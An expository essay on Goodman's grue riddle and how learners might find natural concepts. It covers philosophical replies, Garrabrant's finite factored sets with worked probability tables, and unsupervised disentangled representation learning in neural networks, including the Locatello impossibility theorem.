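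Quine, quoted in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), wrote that the sense of similarity presumably evolved by natural selection, because it led to reasonably successful predictions. He added that people later revise it and eventually adopt scientific standards that are less tied to how things look. The evolutionary account explains why people expect emeralds to be green, but it doesn't show that the expectation is right. Natural selection has acted only before t, and a species whose sense of similarity was going to fail in 2050 would have done just as well until now.

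Dagher proposes that people should extend their experiences, rather than their predicates, into the future. He argues that many predicates fit past emeralds, but those emeralds looked only one way. To apply this rule, a person must already know which future experiences count as the same as past ones, and the grue speaker's standard of sameness is the one in dispute. Dagher limits his claim to people who speak of green, which makes it close to Quine's. What people expect then depends partly on what they are like, and a learner with different senses might not share their expectation.

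### Convex regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors tried to distinguish green from grue by the geometry of colour. He proposed in 1990 that a natural property must occupy a convex region of a space of qualities. A region is convex if every point between any two of its points also lies in it. Orange, for example, is convex because any shade between two shades of orange is also orange.

Colours can be plotted with hue on one axis, where green runs from 0 to 1 and blue from 1 to 2, and time on the other, with t at year 10. If we simplify grue to mean green before t and blue afterwards, a thing of hue 0.8 in year 0 is grue, and so is a thing of hue 1.8 in year 12. The point halfway between them has hue 1.3 in year 6, so it is blue before t and therefore bleen. This means grue is not convex, whereas green is convex because it covers hues from 0 to 1 in every year.

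Täljedal, in *Conceptual Space and Projectibility*, makes two objections. The first starts from Gärdenfors's own remark that it is easy to construct a space in which grue is convex. In the example, this only requires a new scale on which, after year 10, blue takes the values from 0 to 1 and green those from 1 to 2. Gärdenfors replied that such a space has no natural dimensions. But in that case, as Täljedal says, Gärdenfors rejects grue because of the choice of dimensions, not because of convexity.

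Täljedal extends grue to the whole colour circle. At t, green changes places with blue, yellow with violet, and orange with red. This is a mirror reflection, so neighbouring colours are replaced by neighbouring colours. For example, green, which lies between yellow and blue, is replaced by blue, which lies between violet and green. The natural circle therefore can't be identified from the similarities among colours at any one moment. The two circles differ only in how they connect the colours before t with those after it, and the grue speaker disputes this connection.

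His second objection is that many useful predicates aren't convex. Mortal things are alive at one time and dead at another, and fragile things are whole until something hits them hard enough. Yet people correctly predict that other humans are mortal and other glasses are fragile. This objection is less convincing, because these predicates are convex in a different space. On a scale of the force needed to break things, fragile things occupy a single interval at the low end. But this defence weakens Gärdenfors's account, because it requires choosing the space to suit the predicate.

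Täljedal also suggests that a green emerald doesn't support the grue hypothesis. On this view, someone would have to see an emerald both before and after t to confirm that it is grue, just as someone must see a glass whole and then broken to confirm that it is fragile. Two observations are needed to confirm that an emerald changes colour, but on Goodman's definition, an emerald that someone examines before t and finds green is already grue.

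Once the space is fixed, convexity is still a strong restriction because it rules out most of the 2^(2ⁿ) possible concepts. It addresses the second problem, but only for a learner that already has a space in which distances and directions are meaningful.

### Judging colour without a clock

Another reply starts from Richard Swinburne's 1968 observation that people can tell whether a thing is green without knowing the date. *The New Riddle of Induction* illustrates this with a grue-speaking princess. Her captor puts her to sleep, tosses a coin to decide whether to wake her before or after t, and shows her a green emerald. If she doesn't know the date, it is hard to see how she could tell whether the emerald is grue or bleen.

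The grue speaker can object that the story assumes the emerald stays green, since a parallel story about a green-speaking princess could have an emerald that stays grue. To break the tie, the essay's author appeals to evolution. If blue berries are good to eat and green ones are poisonous, an animal needs eyes that respond to the same wavelength in the same way every day. A colour sense that also depended on the date would be more complicated and bring no benefit. One commenter called this circular, because people know about evolution only through inductions they made in ordinary language.

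As an answer to the first problem, the argument is circular, or at least depends on knowledge that a sceptic could reinterpret in terms of grue. Eyes can detect green without knowing the date, but that doesn't guarantee that emeralds will stay green. The argument does bear on the second problem, because anyone can inspect a colour detector to see whether it contains a clock. The machine by the conveyor belt can compute green from its three light readings, but it could compute grue only if its builder added a column for the date. Without that column, grue is not a pattern in the machine's data, so the format of the data excludes grue before any learning begins.

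Whether a predicate is natural in this sense depends on the world as well as on the detector. Mountain hares are brown in summer and white in winter. A zoologist can recognise one from its skull, without knowing the season, and then predict its coat at any time of year. The predicate "brown in summer and white in winter" has the same structure as grue, but it is useful because it is correlated with stable features of the animal, such as its skull. If many gems changed colour together on known dates, and a scratch test could identify them, jewellers would need a word like "grue".

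Assuming exchangeability rules out grue, but it can also stop a learner from finding a genuine pattern over time. Someone who checks one hare each summer and each winter sees brown, white, brown, white. Neth notes that an exchangeable prior depends only on how often each colour occurs, so a person who starts by treating every frequency as equally likely would keep giving the next coat about an even chance of being brown.

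### Redescribing everything

Many of these replies break the symmetry by using some further fact about light, eyes or gems. Norton thinks this is legitimate. For example, gems of the same type generally have the same physical properties, including colour, which supports the prediction that emeralds will stay green. The grue speaker can redescribe this fact to say that gems of the same type generally have the same grue-like properties. But they would then have to redescribe the physics of light, then clocks and prisms, and eventually all of science.

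Norton argues that the disagreement then disappears. If the two complete descriptions match sentence for sentence, no statement in either one can distinguish the worlds they describe. The sensible conclusion is that they describe the same world in different words, just as physicists can describe the same motion from two frames of reference.

He illustrates this with a universe in which every length and every duration doubles at time t while every mass halves. Leaving gravity aside, the laws of physics keep their form. The speed of light is unchanged, since light covers twice the distance in twice the time, and so is Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. An emerald that reflected green light at 550 terahertz before t reflects infrared light at 275 terahertz afterwards. But every clock also runs at half its former speed, and every other instrument changes to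 match, so people still measure 550. "Emeralds are green" and "emeralds are green before t and infrared afterwards" are therefore two ways of stating the same fact, and a good theory of evidence ought to treat them as equally supported.

Norton's argument is persuasive about complete redescriptions, but the case that makes the riddle worrying is very different. A person who fears that the emeralds of 2051 will be blue expects them to match the sky on that day and not the grass. The two possible futures differ in an ordinary way, and the first problem remains for anyone who has to choose between them. On the second problem, Norton's conclusion supports the claim that learners could find concepts in data. If a grue speaker's terms have all the same relations to one another as ours, then "grue" is the word for green in that language, and a learner who had found the right pattern could give it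 either name.

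## Colour as a factor of a probability distribution

A learner needs some way to tell that colour is a better pattern than grue, whatever words it uses. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Scott Garrabrant (2021) proposes a way to do this using only probabilities. He starts from a list of possible observations and the probability of each, then tries to work out which questions about the observations are basic and which merely combine the answers to other questions.

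Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. Borrowing Goodman's words, he calls the symbol bleen if it is blue and 0 or green and 1, and grue if it is green and 0 or blue and 1. This version does not depend on a future date, so a learner can see all four kinds of symbol and count how common each one is. The only remaining problem is how to divide up a distribution the learner already knows.

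### Four probabilities

Garrabrant leaves the probabilities open. Suppose that 80% of the symbols are blue, 70% are 1s, and colour and number are independent.

| | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.56 (grue) | 0.24 (bleen) |
| Green | 0.14 (bleen) | 0.06 (grue) |

Someone who had never heard of colours or numbers could call the four kinds of symbol A, B, C and D, and know only that their probabilities are 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06. There are three ways to split them into two pairs. Colour pairs A with B, number pairs A with C, and bleen pairs B with C.

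Colour and number are independent, since 0.56 of the symbols are both blue and 1, which equals 0.8 × 0.7. Colour and bleen are dependent, because 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38 of the symbols are bleen, and independence would make 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.304 of the symbols both blue and bleen, but the actual share is 0.24. The gap is wider for number and bleen, since 0.14 of the symbols are both 1 and bleen, while independence would require 0.7 × 0.38 = 0.266.

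A quicker test is to arrange the four probabilities in a square, with the answers to one question as rows and the answers to the other as columns, and multiply the two probabilities on each diagonal. The questions are independent exactly when the two products are equal.

| Rows and columns | One diagonal | Other diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| colour and number | 0.56 × 0.06 = 0.0336 | 0.24 × 0.14 = 0.0336 |
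| colour and bleen | 0.56 × 0.14 = 0.0784 | 0.24 × 0.06 = 0.0144 |
| number and bleen | 0.56 × 0.24 = 0.1344 | 0.14 × 0.06 = 0.0084 |

When the four probabilities all differ, at most one arrangement can pass, the square that puts the largest diagonally opposite the smallest. Any other arrangement fails because the largest probability times the second or third largest is always more than the product of the remaining two.

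A learner who had only the four numbers could therefore pick out colour and number and reject bleen. It wouldn't know that one question is about light and the other about shape, but it would know that one splits the symbols 80 to 20, that the other splits them 70 to 30, and that it can answer them separately.

### Partitions and factorisations

Garrabrant extends this idea to any finite set of possibilities. He represents a question as a partition, which groups the possibilities by their answers. "Is it blue?" and "Is it green?" give the same partition of the symbols, so his theory is a way to find the variable colour rather than the value blue.

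A factorisation of a set of possibilities is a set of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that choosing one part from each partition always leaves exactly one possibility. In the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Daniel Filan compares the partitions to the coordinates of a point on a plane. Any horizontal position can be combined with any vertical one, and the two together determine the point.

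The four symbols have four factorisations. Three consist of two questions each: colour and number, colour and bleen, or number and bleen. The fourth is a single question with four answers, "Which symbol is it?" By the definition, a grue speaker's factorisation is as good as anyone else's, and only the probabilities can favour one over another.

The number of factorisations of a set depends on how its size can be written as a product of smaller numbers. A set of six possibilities has 61 factorisations, a set of eight has 1,681, and a set of 24 has more than 4 × 10²¹. If the size is prime, such as seven, the only factorisation is a single question with a different answer for each possibility.

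### What Pearl's method takes as given

Garrabrant started from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed how to infer causes from statistics. Pearl represents each variable as a node in a graph and draws arrows from causes to effects. The pattern of independences among the variables often determines the direction of some of the arrows.

Garrabrant objects that Pearl's method needs someone to supply the variables. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom, for instance, may reason well from the wrong variables. If someone recorded only the colour and bleen of the symbols, Pearl's method would find that the two are correlated, but a correlation between two variables doesn't show which is more basic. Recording number as well would settle the matter.

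The part of Pearl's theory that infers arrows from statistics alone doesn't work well when variables determine one another, as colour and number together determine bleen. This is a problem for the obvious remedy of supplying every definable variable, one for each partition of the possibilities (fifteen for the four symbols), because many of these variables determine one another.

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of three variables whose independences no graph can fully match. Let X be a list of measurements, Y their average, and Z a copy of Y with some random error. Once Y is known, X adds no information about Z. Once X is known, Y adds none either, because X determines Y. A graph that represented both of these facts would also imply that X and Y together give no information about Z, which is false.

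### Histories

Garrabrant uses a factorisation instead of a graph, and calls its partitions factors. They can be thought of as separate sources of randomness. The history of a question is the smallest set of factors whose values determine its answer. If the factors are colour and number, the history of colour contains only colour, and the history of bleen contains both factors. A question with only one possible answer has an empty history.

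There is always a single smallest set of factors that settles a given question. Suppose colour and number together settle some question about printed symbols, and so do colour and size. Take two symbols of the same colour. We can change the number of one to match the other without affecting the answer, because colour and size already settle it. We can then change its size to match too, because colour and number also settle the answer. The two symbols are now identical, so they had the same answer from the start, and colour alone settles the question. The argument requires every combination of colour, number and size to exist, which a factorisation guarantees.

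Garrabrant calls two questions orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. He says one question is before another if the second's history includes all of the first's, and strictly before if it also includes something more. So colour is strictly before bleen. If the factors were settled one at a time, in any order, colour would never be settled after bleen.

If colour and bleen were the factors, however, number would have the longer history, and colour and bleen would both be strictly before it. To determine which questions are really basic, Garrabrant needs a connection between histories and probabilities.

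### Independence in every distribution

A distribution factorises if the factors are independent of one another under it. The main theorem of the 2021 paper is that two questions are orthogonal if and only if they are independent in every distribution that factorises. It also covers questions that are independent once the answer to another question is known. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if

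P(x,z) × P(y,z) = P(x,y,z) × P(z)

for all their answers x, y and z and for every distribution that factorises.

The conditional version needs a more careful definition of history, because learning something can make separate factors depend on each other. Among bleen symbols, anyone who sees that a symbol is blue can tell that it is a 0. Changing the colour of a bleen symbol without changing its number would mean it was no longer bleen. Garrabrant therefore requires a history to be a set of factors that can be varied separately from the rest without leaving the cases under consideration. Among bleen symbols, the history of colour contains both colour and number.

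The theorem speaks of every distribution because two questions can also be independent by accident. Let b be the probability that a symbol is blue and q the probability that it is a 1. Then

P(blue and bleen) − P(blue) × P(bleen) = b(1 − b)(1 − 2q).

For b = 0.8 and q = 0.7 this is 0.24 − 0.304 = −0.064. As long as both colours occur, it is zero if and only if q is one half. Colour and bleen are therefore not orthogonal, although some distributions make them independent. The proof of the general theorem also treats independence as an equation between polynomials, and uses the fact that a polynomial that is zero throughout some region, however small, is zero everywhere.

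### When the probabilities are equal

Suppose now that half the symbols are 1s, while 80% are still blue. Blue 0 and blue 1 then each have probability 0.4, green 0 and green 1 each have probability 0.1, and colour is independent of both number and bleen. Exchanging 0 and 1 on only the green symbols would turn number into bleen without changing the probabilities. The distribution therefore gives the learner no reason to choose colour and number as factors over colour and bleen.

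Colour is independent of number and of bleen, but it can't be orthogonal to both. Number and bleen together determine colour, so every factor in colour's history must be in the history of number or bleen. If colour were orthogonal to both, it would share no factors with either, so its history would be empty and all the symbols would have the same colour. At least one of the independences must therefore be accidental, but the distribution doesn't show which.

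Colour is unaffected in this case because it belongs to both factorisations. If instead half the symbols are blue and 70% are 1s, number belongs to both factorisations, and colour becomes interchangeable with bleen.

When both probabilities are one half, each symbol has probability 0.25 and any two of the three questions are independent. Any reshuffling of the four symbols leaves the distribution unchanged, and some turn colour into bleen. No method based only on this distribution could therefore select colour over bleen, and Garrabrant acknowledges that his theory has no reasonable way to treat this case.

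Garrabrant told Filan that a probability of one half or one quarter is a "special coincidence" in the theory, but that people may have good reasons for assigning such probabilities. Someone who sees no difference between several possibilities will often consider them equally likely. Events can then easily be independent by accident. With a fair die, the chance of an even number is 1/2, the chance of a number no higher than two is 1/3, and the chance of both is 1/6, so the two events are independent although one roll decides them both. Garrabrant was considering adding rules to the theory about which answers or factors can be swapped. Such rules might allow it to represent a fair coin, but they couldn't provide a reason to prefer colour when all four probabilities are equal.

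A learner might do better with more than one distribution. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that when two coins are fair, the first coin is independent of whether the coins differ, but this stops being true if one of the coins is slightly unfair. The two coins remain independent of each other under any such change. They prove that if two variables are independent throughout some small region of the distributions that factorise, they are orthogonal. If a printer's settings drift from day to day, colour and number might stay independent throughout, while colour and bleen are independent only on days when exactly half the symbols are 1s. A different printer might choose the colour and then choose separately whether to make the symbol bleen, so that colour and bleen would stay independent instead. The learner could tell these printers apart by watching them drift, even if both began with four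 equal probabilities.

### Working out the order without knowing the factors

A learner doesn't usually know the factors in advance, so Garrabrant asks what follows from an orthogonality database, a list of some questions that are orthogonal to each other and some that are not. The learner might compile this list from the independences it observes.

In Garrabrant's first example, the possibilities are the four strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the database contains two facts. The first bit is orthogonal to whether the bits match, and whether they match is not orthogonal to itself. The second fact means that the bits sometimes match and sometimes don't, because only a question with an empty history shares no factor with itself. He proves from these facts that the first bit is strictly before the second.

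Suppose a machine records each symbol as two bits. The first bit is 1 if the symbol is blue, and the second is 1 if it is bleen. The bits match for all the 0s and only the 0s, which are either blue and bleen or green and grue. Whether the bits match therefore gives the number. In the database, colour is orthogonal to number, and number varies.

Bleen and number together determine colour, so each factor in colour's history is in the history of bleen or of number. It can't be in the history of number, because colour and number are orthogonal. Bleen's history therefore includes all of colour's, and by the same argument it includes all of number's. Since number varies, its history contains at least one factor, which is not in colour's history. So bleen depends on everything colour depends on and at least one other factor. The machine's code used colour and bleen as the two basic variables, but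 the learner can discover that bleen is not basic.

The proof allows for hidden structure behind the four strings. Garrabrant defines a model as a factored set of hidden possibilities and a rule that maps each one to an observation. For example, a printer might have three switches that turn on and off at random. It prints in blue if switch 1 or switch 2 is on, and switch 3 sets the number. The switches give eight hidden possibilities, which produce four observations. Colour's history contains switches 1 and 2, number's contains switch 3, and bleen's contains all three, so colour is still strictly before bleen.

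If switch 1 is on half the time and switch 2 is on 60% of the time, 80% of the symbols will be blue, since both switches are off in 20% of cases (0.5 × 0.4). A printer with a single switch for colour, on 80% of the time, would produce the same data. The learner can therefore find out that colour is more basic than bleen without finding out how many hidden factors determine colour.

Even this conclusion needs an assumption because, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, every distribution also has a trivial model with only one factor. A printer could spin a wheel whose four sectors take up 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06 of the circle. Colour, number and bleen would all have the same history, and none would come before another. This model fits the data perfectly, but it makes the equality of 0.56 × 0.06 and 0.24 × 0.14 a coincidence. Garrabrant told Filan that if two variables look independent in a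 lot of data, it is reasonable to assume that they are orthogonal in whatever produced the data. The assumption is reasonable, but it is an inductive bias that the learner brings to the data, and Pearl's method relies on a similar one.

### Whether basic concepts are good concepts

Garrabrant suggests that being basic in this sense is "part of what it means to be a good concept". One point in favour is that basic concepts can describe a distribution with fewer numbers. Describing the symbols by colour and number takes two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.7. Describing them by colour and bleen takes three: the proportion of symbols that are blue, the proportion of blue ones that are bleen, and the proportion of green ones that are bleen. Ten independent yes-or-no factors need only ten probabilities, whereas an arbitrary distribution over the same 1,024 possibilities needs 1,023.

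Basic concepts also make it easier to keep up with changes. If the printer runs short of blue ink and only 60% of the symbols are blue, the share of 1s stays at 70%, but the share of bleen symbols rises from 38% to 46%, so a person who thinks in terms of bleen has more to relearn.

But being basic isn't enough to make a concept useful. A random scratch that is independent of everything else would be a factor, but most people wouldn't need a word for it. Colour in the example is also of little use for prediction, because it is independent of number. Garrabrant's test is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's, which favours words for correlated properties.

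A concept can also be useful without being basic. Suppose a clerk puts a dot on 90% of the bleen symbols and 10% of the grue ones. Blue symbols then have a dot 34% of the time and green ones 66% of the time, so colour is some guide to the dot. But anyone who knows whether a symbol is bleen learns nothing more about the dot from its colour or number, so "bleen" is the word people in the clerk's office would need most. Colour still comes before bleen. The example has the same structure as the second one in Garrabrant's paper, and he could infer that colour is strictly before bleen and bleen is strictly before the dot from three facts about what is orthogonal and three about what isn't.

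Temperature, a more familiar case, depends on the kinetic energy of every particle in a gas. If the energies of the particles are the factors, the energy of any one particle is strictly before the temperature, but hardly anyone wants to know the energy of one particle. Garrabrant himself mentions a different mark of a good abstraction, that it contains all the information in the details that is relevant to what a person cares about. Temperature and the clerk's "bleen" do well by that standard. The order of histories explains what is odd about bleen in a world where nothing else depends on it, but it doesn't rank concepts by their usefulness.

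### Correlated properties

Colour is independent of number on the printed symbols, but in the world an object's colour is usually correlated with what kind of object it is. Suppose a crate contains apples and pears in these proportions.

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Pear | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The products for the three possible squares are 0.12 and 0.02, 0.08 and 0.03, and 0.04 and 0.06. The two products differ in every square, so no pair of independent questions divides up these four possibilities. Colour is therefore not a factor for a learner restricted to factors it can observe directly.

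A model with hidden factors can still describe the crate. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any graph of causes into such a model by giving each variable a separate factor for every combination of values that its direct causes can take. If the kind of fruit influences its colour, there are three factors. The first determines whether the fruit is an apple (probability 0.6), the second determines its colour if it is an apple (red with probability 2/3), and the third determines its colour if it is a pear (red with probability 1/4). Kind depends only on the first factor and colour depends on all three, so kind is strictly before colour.

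The arrow could equally well point from colour to kind. Half of the fruit is red, 80% of the red fruit is apples, and 40% of the green fruit is apples. A model that generates colour first and then kind from these proportions fits the same table perfectly, so the four probabilities don't determine which of the two is more basic.

Further variables might settle the matter, as the dot did for bleen. Garrabrant also speculates that a learner could sometimes infer factors without observing any independence. A model with n yes-or-no factors has only n probabilities to adjust, so if it produces more than n + 1 distinguishable observations, it can fit only a small subset of the possible distributions. A distribution in that subset would be a clue to the factors. This doesn't help with the crate, because three factors produce only four kinds of fruit.

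*Factored Space Models* thus makes it possible to describe correlated concepts and to model a concept together with the details that determine it. Its theorems show what follows from a given factored space, but they don't provide a way for a learner to choose one.

### From probabilities to samples

A learner will also hardly ever see the two products exactly equal in a sample. A thousand symbols from the original printer might have counts of 563, 236, 138 and 63. The products are then 563 × 63 = 35,469 and 236 × 138 = 32,568, even though colour and number are independent. The learner has to decide how large a difference to attribute to chance.

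Small departures from independence are hard to detect. If 51% of the symbols are 1s and 80% are blue, colour and bleen are no longer independent, but the magnitude of their correlation is only about 0.016. A learner would need roughly 16,000 symbols for a correlation that small to reach twice the typical sampling error. When Filan asked how the method could apply to a single life, which can't be repeated, Garrabrant answered that this kind of inference makes the most sense for a trial that one can repeat "an obnoxious number of times".

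Even with perfect knowledge of what is orthogonal, working out the consequences may be difficult. In 2021 Garrabrant didn't know whether any procedure could always decide from a database whether one question must be before another. A search through larger and larger models will eventually find a counterexample if there is one, but otherwise it will never end, unless someone can prove that models above a certain size needn't be checked. He also left open whether there is an efficient method, and he proved his theorem only for finite sets. With infinitely many independent bits, the all-zeros sequence and the all-ones sequence can't both have positive probability, so whether all the bits are 0 is always independent of whether all the bits are 1, even though both questions depend on every bit.

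### Choosing the possible observations

Garrabrant's method needs a list of the observations that the learner can tell apart, though it doesn't need variables. Suppose the green ink is so faint that the learner can't read the number on green symbols. The learner can then distinguish only three observations, with probabilities 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20. Three is a prime number, so these observations can't be factorised into separate questions. No two questions about them are independent unless at least one has only one possible answer. The printer works as before, but the learner no longer has the evidence that colour is basic.

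In other respects the method depends less on the format of the data than clustering does. Changing the units makes no difference, and neither does recording bleen in place of number, as long as the same observations remain distinct. This is because the method treats each observation as only a name with a probability. For the same reason, it can't use the fact that dark blue looks more like light blue than like yellow, which was the only kind of information Carnap allowed himself. It would have to learn the probability of each shade separately. This is easy for four symbols, but a black-and-white picture of only ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, and no learner will ever see more than a tiny fraction of them.

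## Neural networks that try to separate colour, shape and size

A neural network is a program that adjusts many internal numbers until its output fits the examples. It can use similarities between pictures, which Garrabrant's method ignores. Two photographs of a ball under slightly different lamps have nearly the same pixel values, so a network will usually respond to both in nearly the same way. From about 2017, computer scientists used neural networks to look for colour, shape and size in unlabelled pictures.

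Researchers mostly used computer-drawn pictures, because they then knew which factors had produced each one. Each picture in Shapes3D, a popular collection, shows a single object in a room. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) lists the six factors that determine each picture: the hues of the floor, the wall and the object (ten values each), and the object's size (eight), shape (four) and orientation (fifteen). The collection has one picture for each combination, so it has 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000 pictures. Each picture has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and the network receives only these 12,288 numbers.

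The network has to describe each picture with a short list of numbers, usually ten, in which each factor has its own number. Researchers call such a list a disentangled representation. If two pictures differ only in the object's hue, their lists should differ in only one number.

A learner with separate coordinates for colour, shape and size could build concepts from them. *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (Clark, Lerchner and colleagues, 2021) treats a concept as a partial description that fixes some features and leaves others open. The concept of a cannonball, for example, specifies that it is black, round and heavy but leaves its location open. The theory takes the features as given, and Clark and colleagues assume that unsupervised learning can supply them.

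### The β-VAE and its penalty

Most of the early work used variational autoencoders (VAEs), which are pairs of networks that compress pictures and then redraw them. The encoder takes a picture x and outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each of the ten coordinates. The program picks each coordinate's value at random from the bell curve with that mean and spread. The decoder takes the ten values, together called z, and tries to redraw the picture.

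Higgins and colleagues introduced a variant called the β-VAE in 2017. Its training adjusts both networks to maximise the average, over all pictures, of

E[log p(x|z)] − β × D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder gives the original picture a high probability. In the second term, q(z|x) stands for the encoder's bell curves for this picture, and p(z) for a fixed distribution in which all ten coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and spread 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the first distribution is from the second. For a single coordinate it equals

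½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture incurs no penalty, but it also gives the decoder no information. A coordinate with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 conveys a fairly exact value and incurs a penalty of about 2.3 in an ordinary VAE, where β = 1. If β is 4, the penalty for the same coordinate rises to 9.2, so training favours precision only where it greatly improves the redrawn picture.

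Averaged over all pictures, the divergence equals the mutual information between pictures and coordinates plus the divergence of the overall distribution of coordinate values from p(z). A higher β therefore makes the network keep less information about each picture and pushes the coordinates towards independence. Kim and Mnih argued in 2018 that there was no need to penalise information about the pictures. Their FactorVAE adds a penalty only for dependence among the coordinates, which for two coordinates is their mutual information. These methods assumed that if the true factors are independent, independent coordinates should match them.

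### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a paper first circulated in 2018, proved that independence isn't enough. The simplest case has two factors, say hue z₁ and size z₂, which are independent and each follow the standard bell curve. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

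Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

A rotation leaves areas and distances from the centre unchanged, so u² + v² = z₁² + z₂², and the density of u and v is (1/2π) exp(−(u² + v²)/2). This density is again the product of two standard bell curves, so u and v are also independent.

Two machines can produce the same pictures with the same frequencies from different basic factors. One draws z₁ and z₂ at random and paints an object with hue z₁ and size z₂. The other draws u and v at random, calculates z₁ = (u − v)/√2 and z₂ = (u + v)/√2, and then paints in the same way. If only the hue increases by 1, u rises by 0.71 and v falls by 0.71, so a representation that is disentangled for one machine is entangled for the other. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues stress that even an infinite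 number of pictures would not help.

A preference for short descriptions doesn't favour hue and size over u and v either. The first layer of a decoder typically multiplies its inputs by a table of adjustable numbers, so a decoder for u and v can be exactly as large as one for hue and size, with different numbers in the table.

The theorem covers any independent factors with a continuous distribution, including those whose distribution changes under rotation. Suppose hue and size are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proof first converts each value into the point on the standard bell curve with the same share of cases below it. A hue of 0.84 becomes 1 and a size of 0.50 becomes 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.71 and −0.71, which convert back to 0.76 and 0.24. The new numbers are also independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both hue and size. Other angles work too,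 so there are infinitely many such pairs.

This result does not apply to the four-cell example of the printed symbols, because that example has only four possibilities and their probabilities all differ. A new description could leave the distribution unchanged only by exchanging possibilities that are equally likely. In Shapes3D every picture has the same probability, so a learner that used only the probabilities could not find colour there, just as it could not if the four symbols were equally likely. A network that succeeds must do so because of how the pixels change from one picture to the next and because of its own biases.

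Training a VAE does break the symmetry, because the encoder blurs each coordinate separately. Suppose accurate reconstruction requires a blur of at most 0.1 in hue but allows 0.5 in size. A blur of width σ adds roughly −ln σ to the training loss, so separate coordinates for hue and size add 2.3 + 0.7 = 3.0. If the coordinates were u and v, both would need a blur of 0.1 to keep the hue equally exact, which would add 4.6. Separating hue from size therefore lowers the loss, but only because one of them needs more precision than the other. Rolinek and colleagues established this kind of preference in 2019, as Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) note in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. Whether this inductive bias leads to the factors people have in mind depends on the pictures.

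### Twelve thousand networks

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well such biases worked in practice. They compared six variants of the VAE on seven collections of pictures, including Shapes3D, cars (Cars3D), simple flat shapes (dSprites), and a version of dSprites with patches of Munch's *The Scream* as backgrounds. They ran each method on each collection at six strengths of its penalty and from 50 random starting points, training 12,600 networks in total. Every network had the same architecture and ten coordinates.

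They graded the networks with six scores, all of which require knowing the true factors. The FactorVAE score, for instance, is computed from batches of pictures that share one factor, such as the object's hue, by finding the coordinate that varies least in each batch. In a good representation, this is always the same coordinate for hue and a different one for size. The DCI disentanglement score is based on predicting each factor from the ten coordinates. A coordinate gets the maximum score if it helps to predict only one factor, and zero if it helps equally with all of them.

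The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point. A run with a poor setting often beat one with a good setting because it had a better starting point. We would expect roughly this result if several descriptions fit the pictures about equally well and the network learned one of them by chance, but the experiment doesn't show that this is the cause.

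Because a lucky run is useful only if someone can recognise it, Locatello and colleagues tried to identify good networks with measures that need no labels, such as how accurately the decoder redrew the pictures and how independent the coordinates were. None reliably picked out the networks with high scores. The researchers also used labels on one collection to choose a method and penalty strength, then tested those settings on new runs. The resulting network did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 80.7% of trials when the collection and score stayed the same and only the starting point changed. This fell to 59.3% on a different collection, and to 54.9%, close to chance, when the score was also different.

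Strengthening the penalties made the randomly drawn values of the coordinates less dependent on one another. But in most of the methods, it unexpectedly made their means, which researchers normally use as the representation, more correlated.

Locatello reports in his thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the pictures were enough to train and recognise disentangled representations on seven collections. For Shapes3D, that would be between 48 and 2,400 pictures. The unlabelled pictures evidently narrow the choice of representation a great deal, but some labels are still needed to settle it.

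### Results in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have surpassed the scores in these experiments by using stronger picture generators, such as diffusion models and flow matching, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports a FactorVAE score of 0.931 and a DCI score of 0.710 (both out of 1) for its method on MPI3D-toy, a set of computer-generated pictures of a robot arm. The best VAE in the comparison scored 0.410 and 0.300. The new method's lead over other diffusion methods was much smaller. The method in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) found all six factors of Shapes3D. Both are the developers' own comparisons, but the improvement over the VAEs is too large to dismiss.

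The theorem still applies to these methods, so their success must come from better biases, from information in the choice of settings, or from both. *What We Don't C* (2025) reports that unsupervised methods typically need the true factors for validation. A developer who tries six penalty strengths and keeps the one that scores best against those factors has used labels, even if the network was not trained on them. This is probably the most common hidden use of labels in the field, and it's hard to tell from a table of scores how much it contributed to the results.

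A network with a perfect score on Shapes3D could still lack the human concept of colour. It would have separate coordinates for the hues of the floor, the wall and the object, and nothing in the task requires it to represent a red wall and a red ball similarly, even though people call both red. Hue also fits poorly on a single coordinate, because hues form a circle, which can't be laid out along a line without separating some neighbours.

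### Assumptions about the sources

The oldest way around the problem is independent component analysis. It assumes that the observations are weighted sums of independent sources, as when two microphones each record a different mixture of two voices. Statisticians had known since at least the 1950s that sources that follow a bell curve can't be identified, and independent component analysis solved the problem by allowing at most one such source. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) reviews this history.

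Two sources spread evenly between −1 and 1 show why. Plotted against each other, their values fill a square, which a rotation of 45 degrees turns into a diamond. Call the new coordinates u and v. When u is 0, v can be anywhere between −1.41 and 1.41, but when u is at its maximum of 1.41, v must be 0. This dependence between u and v is a sign that the learner should keep turning the axes.

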